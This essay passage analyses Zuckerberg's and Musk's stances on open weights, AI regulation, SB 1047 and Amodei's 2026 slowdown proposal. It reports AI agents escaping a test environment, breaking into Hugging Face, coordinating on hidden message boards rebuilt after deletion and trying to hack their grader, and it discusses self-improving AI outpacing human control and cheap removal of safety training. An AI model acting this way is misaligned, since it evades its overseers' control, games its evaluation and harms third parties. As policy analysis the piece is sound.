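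Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, has the right word in the headline, because there are conditions. The licence has "limited commercial terms", under which "many developers" can use the model for free, so presumably some cannot. And Meta did not open its best work. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 six weeks earlier and would not say whether it would ever publish those weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that, by Meta's own account, the open model is also less capable than Muse Wonder, which came out three days before it. (Wonder's weights must have been closed, or Meta could not have called the weaker model the most capable open one in the US.)

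Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and said the model met its internal thresholds for release. The announcement also recommends software for training the model further. Further training is a main reason to release open weights, but people can use the same software to remove the safety training. Meta put detailed test results in the documentation and promised the full evaluation report "soon", which is an odd order because open weights can't be recalled once they are released.

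The commercial limits in the licence are not there for safety, since criminals would ignore them. The thresholds and the extra training suggest some real caution. Holding back the newest models would make sense for either commercial or safety reasons.

### Spreading superintelligence as the safeguard

*The Future is for Everyone*, the 6,500-word Meta essay that Zuckerberg published with Glimmer, is his fullest account of why wide access is safe. He argues that because people want incompatible things, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', and so could not be benevolent to everyone, however well it was engineered. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power in which people and institutions with competing interests check each other, as in a democracy.

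His main example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, he argues, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better help. He makes the same argument about hacking and business. So he wants as many people and companies as possible to have AI agents that pursue their users' goals, and he wants several laboratories to build models with different values. By "alignment" he means that an agent shares its user's values rather than the company's.

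This is a good argument if the danger is tyranny. A government or company with the only superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and promises of benevolence would be a poor safeguard. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for a lab to train powerful models and keep them to itself, and many people who dislike him would agree. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future called him "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but said he was right about the importance of open models (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

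It is less clear that Meta's plan would spread power. Most people would use an agent on computers controlled by Meta or another large company, rather than run an 816-billion-parameter model at home. They would get the agent free or at a price set by auction, and the company could change it or switch it off. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which not even Meta could see what people tell their agents. That would remove one source of Meta's power over users but leave the others. The Lowy Institute objected that the issue is who controls the distribution and under what safeguards, and Lane said that only Meta would gain if everyone used systems it designed.

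Zuckerberg accepts that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's board of directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is better than leaving those decisions to the chief executive alone, and he invited other laboratories to do the same. But this is the company's ordinary board, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect it. The essay also leaves open whether the directors could stop a release that failed their criteria.

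### When attack is easier than defence

The lawyer example works because a trial is symmetrical. Both sides follow the same rules in the same court, so two equally good lawyers roughly cancel each other out. Crime is often less symmetrical, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, however many attempts the defender stops.

Software is the more hopeful case. Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, then send a fix to millions of machines within hours. Zuckerberg points to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and used open ones to patch its systems after a break-in. In the long run, he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, attackers can exploit flaws that hospitals and water companies are slow to patch.

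His safeguard for this period is a head start for defenders, much as in the 2024 letter, rather than equal access. He wants law enforcement and the military to have more computing power than criminals and, in some cases, better models. Laboratories would also give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems before the public got the finished ones. A head start seems sensible, but its value depends on its length, and he warns in the same essay against any policy that delays American releases "even by a month".

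Biology is a much harder case for his argument. A defender with a thousand times the attacker's computing power still has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, while the disease spreads by itself. Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" here, and observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. But that record comes from a time when the work took scarce expertise, and people worry that AI could supply it. If even one person in ten million wanted to start a pandemic, a billion users would include a hundred such people.

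He proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. Both are good ideas regardless of who has the AI. Beyond that, he writes that if harmful examples emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy". Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that this is not a plan for a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The reply seems right, and it applies most strongly to open weights, because Meta could adjust its next model but not the copies of the last one that people have already downloaded.

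### Systems that no user controls

The balance of power also depends on each AI serving somebody. Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But wide use shows that people trust a product, and their trust can be mistaken. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, and New Mexico has designated Meta a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Users would drop an agent that got their recipes wrong, but they would have much more trouble noticing one that behaved well every day and badly in a rare, high-stakes situation.

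He also expects agents to check one another. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against this. Platformer reports that an OpenAI agent broke in after escaping a test environment, and that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the escape on secret message boards, which they rebuilt after the company deleted them. Models from rival companies might cooperate less readily than one laboratory's agents, but nobody had told these agents to work together against their developer. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter.

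The essay's most candid passage is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Zuckerberg thinks any laboratory that refuses to let its AI do this will fall behind. He also grants that such an AI could become "the singular superintelligence we fear", perhaps by getting a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. His remedy is for the laboratories to build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. (Zuckerberg (2026) said in September that Meta had made this commitment.)

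His own figure undermines the remedy. Suppose people direct 99% of the world's computing power and a self-improving system has the other 1%. If the system uses its share a hundred times as efficiently, it can do slightly more than everyone else combined. The balance would be gone even though the laboratories had kept their commitment. The remedy could still work if the efficiency gains quickly reached everybody's agents. He says that rivals copy innovations within months, but a system that keeps improving itself might be several steps ahead by then.

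Trust in personal agents would not help either, because Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving AI is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". He does not consider this harmful in itself as long as the balance of power favours people, and he wants laboratories to watch such systems and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour. His argument is circular in the case that matters most, because the balance of power is supposed to keep the AI safe but can last only if the AI is already fairly safe.

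### His quarrel with doom

In the essay, Zuckerberg finds it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". He does not understand why anyone who expects AI to take most people's jobs and leave humanity largely irrelevant would "rush to build that future". This is a fair complaint about Musk, given his reported speech to Cursor's staff, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, because people can act inconsistently with true beliefs. Some people who hold this belief, like Aguirre, are also not building AI at all.

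Zuckerberg's views have changed a lot since 2017, when he was defending programs that read scans and steer cars. He now expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years". Like Musk, he treats its arrival as settled. "The defining question of our age isn't whether superintelligence will exist", he wrote in a Wall Street Journal op-ed quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. He used to call open release necessary, but now he releases "some" models openly, and so far these have not included the best ones.

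Zuckerberg still rejects predictions of doom, but he can no longer say, as he did in his backyard, that he doesn't understand the scenarios, because he has since described one of them quite well. He told Axios that he worries more about centralization than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". He may be right to, but, as in 2017, he gave no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

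## Laws and slowdown proposals: where the two stood from 2023 to 2026

On 13 September 2023, Musk and Zuckerberg both attended a closed meeting at the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had invited about twenty executives, researchers, union leaders and civil-rights advocates to advise senators on AI. He asked who thought government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand.

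That agreement covered little. Musk, who had announced xAI two months earlier, told reporters afterwards that AI needed a "referee" and that government should act before things went wrong, which was more or less his 2017 position. Zuckerberg, in remarks that Meta published, accepted that government was ultimately responsible for balancing the interests at stake, but asked Congress to support innovation as well as safeguards. He named safety and access as the two defining issues, and argued for open models on grounds of access.

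People in the room described a sharper exchange to the Washington Post. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said his group had spent $800 to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, Meta's open model, and had then used it to get instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find the same information on the internet. He may well have been right about Llama 2, but his answer becomes less reassuring as models improve.

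### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering the largest AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan to guard against disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

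Musk endorsed the bill in a tweet on 26 August. He called it a "tough call" that would "make some people upset", and said California should "probably" pass it. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Musk had no obvious need to support a law that could have bound his own company. Although a tweet takes little effort, this one is the best evidence that he still supported regulation once it would apply to him.

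Meta opposed the bill chiefly because of open models, objecting that a developer would have to answer for what strangers did with a model after release. Legislators partly addressed this by shifting responsibility for a modified model to anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying it. But stripping out safety training costs a few hundred dollars, so Meta would have remained responsible for the modification that worried people most. This could be seen as a flaw in the bill or as its purpose, depending on who should bear the risk of an open release. The bill's supporters thought the company that chose to release the model should bear it.

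Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous, and could miss smaller models that were just as risky. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as bad for innovation.

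### Amodei's proposal and Musk's three words

According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, the argument over a slowdown restarted in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of OpenAI agents. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

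Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not show how he reached this forecast. The incident had already happened, though, and he added that milder ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

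He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid rivals to coordinate.
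3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

Training would continue under this plan, with more time between advances. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and hack. He wrote that a pause had made "little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about such behaviour from them.

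Within hours Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*). Axios reported that he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, which is wrong, because he signed the 2023 pause letter. (So he was endorsing an essay that dismissed the idea behind a letter he had signed.)

It is hard to infer much from Musk's three-word reply, which contained no promise. Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed that day, and promised to give independent evaluators the same sort of access, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In July, Musk had told The Economist that even if a stop button existed, people probably shouldn't press it. His two statements are compatible, since slowing is not stopping, but he had also wanted rivals to spend only a week or two inspecting each other's models, and Amodei was asking for far more.

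On 14 September President Trump called the idea behind the proposal a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that, as of 17 September, neither Musk nor Altman had publicly defended the position they had just taken, and remarks that Musk had lost nothing by his endorsement.

### Zuckerberg's argument from incentives

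Zuckerberg answered on 15 September, three days after the essay, in a post that did not name Anthropic. He argued that every laboratory already has the incentive and the ability to go at a safe pace, so nobody needs to coordinate. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, made a similar case that day, saying companies should pause if they find a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

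The first incentive comes from customers. Zuckerberg had argued in August that they won't use agents they can't trust. He now added that alignment is becoming one of the abilities companies compete on, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He is surely right about failures that users notice.

But customers care mostly about what happens to themselves, and Hugging Face was not the user of the agents that broke into it. An agent can also do harm without disobeying anyone. In the week of Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its chatbot, Claude, in attempts to make biological weapons and to scam users of dating apps. Those people presumably would not have complained that Claude was too compliant. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and it is the standard example of how a market can fail even when its customers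 are satisfied.

The second incentive is legal liability, which is supposed to cover this gap by making companies pay for harm to others. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about its platforms' dangers to children and teenagers, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). The settlement shows that liability is real and expensive, but if the states are right, many years of facing that risk had not changed how Meta designed its products. Meta had also opposed SB 1047, in part because the bill would have held it responsible for harm done with its open models. It can't easily rely on liability as the safeguard after fighting a clearer version of it.

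Even a well-run court system has trouble with very large harms. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten or a thousand times its value. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Musk complained to the governors in 2017 that rules arrive only after the damage, and compensation awarded in court also always comes after the harm.

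### The delay of Muse

Zuckerberg's best evidence that a company can slow down alone was Muse, a personal agent that has its own computer and works for its user around the clock (Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*). Meta launched it in early September, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company had held it back for several months to work on safety and security. He added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

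If that account is right, the delay matters, because Meta was behind its rivals and still gave up months without suffering any obvious disaster. Safety may not have been the only cause, though. In early July Zuckerberg told employees that the development of agents "has not accelerated in the way we expected" over the previous four months, as SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta’s agentic AI efforts aren’t progressing as fast* (2026) reported. Safety concerns and slow progress may both have delayed the product, and outsiders can't tell how many months each added.

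A larger problem is that Meta delayed a launch, but Amodei was worried about what happens before launch. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, and AI that helps build its successor does so inside the company, where no customer sees it. A company could delay every product for a year and still train more capable models as fast as its chips allowed.

The jab about calling on everyone else is partly fair. Amodei did commit Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone, but he wanted the slowdown itself to be coordinated, partly so that companies could take more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His reason is that if caution makes a company fall behind, each company will be less cautious than they would all choose to be together, however sincere they are. To answer this, Zuckerberg has to argue that caution does little to set a company back, or even wins it customers.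 Muse gives some support for that, but only for one product over a few months, and it doesn't show what Meta would do if caution meant staying a year behind.

He did partly agree with Amodei about evaluators. In his post, he called outside evaluators "industry best practice" and said that Meta already used them "in several areas". He also wanted a larger and more diverse supply of them, which Kitson read as a dig at Anthropic, since critics accuse it of favouring evaluators with whom it has close links. Wanting this is reasonable, because an evaluator who depends on one company's goodwill is a poor check on that company.

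As a remedy for recursive self-improvement, he repeated the proposal from his August essay that companies commit most of their computing power to serving people. He gave no percentage and no way to check that they had done so. The computing power left over could be very large. Meta's AI infrastructure was passing five gigawatts in October, according to *Muse Wonder*, an interview with Zuckerberg and his AI chief, Alexandr Wang (Cheeky Pint, 2026). If four fifths of that served users, the remaining gigawatt would still roughly equal the capacity of Colossus 2, Musk's largest data centre.

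Zuckerberg left his better objection to a slowdown out of the post. That month he said on a podcast that he was much more worried about a few laboratories or people controlling such powerful AI, and called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to hold back their models (The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*). Allowing more time for safety checks could prolong the period when a few companies have powerful systems that nobody else can use. Amodei's embedded evaluators would reduce secrecy by letting outsiders see such systems, but outsiders still wouldn't have the systems themselves.

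### Who gains from slowing down

Each side accused the other of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't want the industry to police itself. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, accused Zuckerberg of trying to protect Meta while it caught up.

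Both charges are plausible, but neither shows whether a slowdown would help. They also don't predict positions very well. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that his company was behind too, yet he backed Amodei. He may have hoped the leaders would stop while he caught up, but a company in his position has selfish reasons both to support a slowdown and to oppose one, so self-interest does little to explain which it chooses.

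Zuckerberg repeated his view in an NBC News interview that Reuters reported on 26 September. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said, adding that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right".

### What they did next

Three days later Zuckerberg was at the White House for the signing of an industry-wide agreement that he had largely written. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to the state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and discussed it with him. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and circulated a draft. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, five people familiar with the meeting told Politico he was the chief architect, though two of them said Huang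 and administration officials had helped shape the text.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement with no penalties or deadlines. Companies that sign it promise four layers of safety controls, including internal checks, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Meta and xAI among them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos had come to the lunch.

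The accord is mostly consistent with Zuckerberg's earlier position. It coordinates what companies check but lets each one choose its own speed, as he had argued it should, and it relies on oversight by the board, which he had proposed for Meta in August. Still, he had gone from saying that the industry needed no coordination to organising some, and he told reporters that the accord was "a start". A cynic would say that a mild promise is a good way to head off a strict law, but the accord might have the opposite effect, because the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

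Neither man's company visibly slowed. Three days after Musk replied "Dario is right", Fortune reported that he was living in an Airstream trailer in Memphis to oversee xAI's "biggest expansion yet". Building data centres is compatible with wanting everyone to slow down together. But Musk could have taken Amodei's first step alone, as Anthropic did and Altman promised to do, and he did not offer to do so in his reply. Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more capable model, in October, after committing more than $100 billion to computing. Zuckerberg had never said he would slow down, so on this point his conduct was more consistent with his words than Musk's was.

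In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his proposal into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Amodei still rejected a general pause. Musk's three words in September do not commit him to any of this, and some of it is hard to reconcile with his view that officials without deep technical knowledge can hardly judge whether a model is safe. Zuckerberg's argument against coordination would apply fully to the speed limits.

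Meta also declined to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed that month. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines, so the agreement was not much more demanding than the accord Zuckerberg had drafted.

### How outsiders rate the two companies

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Meta and xAI promised to publish plans for handling the worst risks of their models. Meta published its plan in February 2025 and said it would stop developing a system whose critical risks it could not reduce. This put into writing Zuckerberg's idea of a company slowing down on its own. xAI published a draft the same month, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released Grok 4 in July before finishing the plan.

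Independent graders have given Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta similar safety ratings. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on their risk assessments, current harms, safety plans, governance, openness and preparation for existential risk. In the December 2025 edition, Meta and xAI each got a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. No company scored above a D on existential risk. xAI's grade shows no sign of favouritism, although Musk has helped to fund the institute. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave Meta 22% and xAI 18% for risk management alone, based on what the companies had published. Both sets of ratings cover policies and paperwork, and they predate Muse and the newer versions of Grok.
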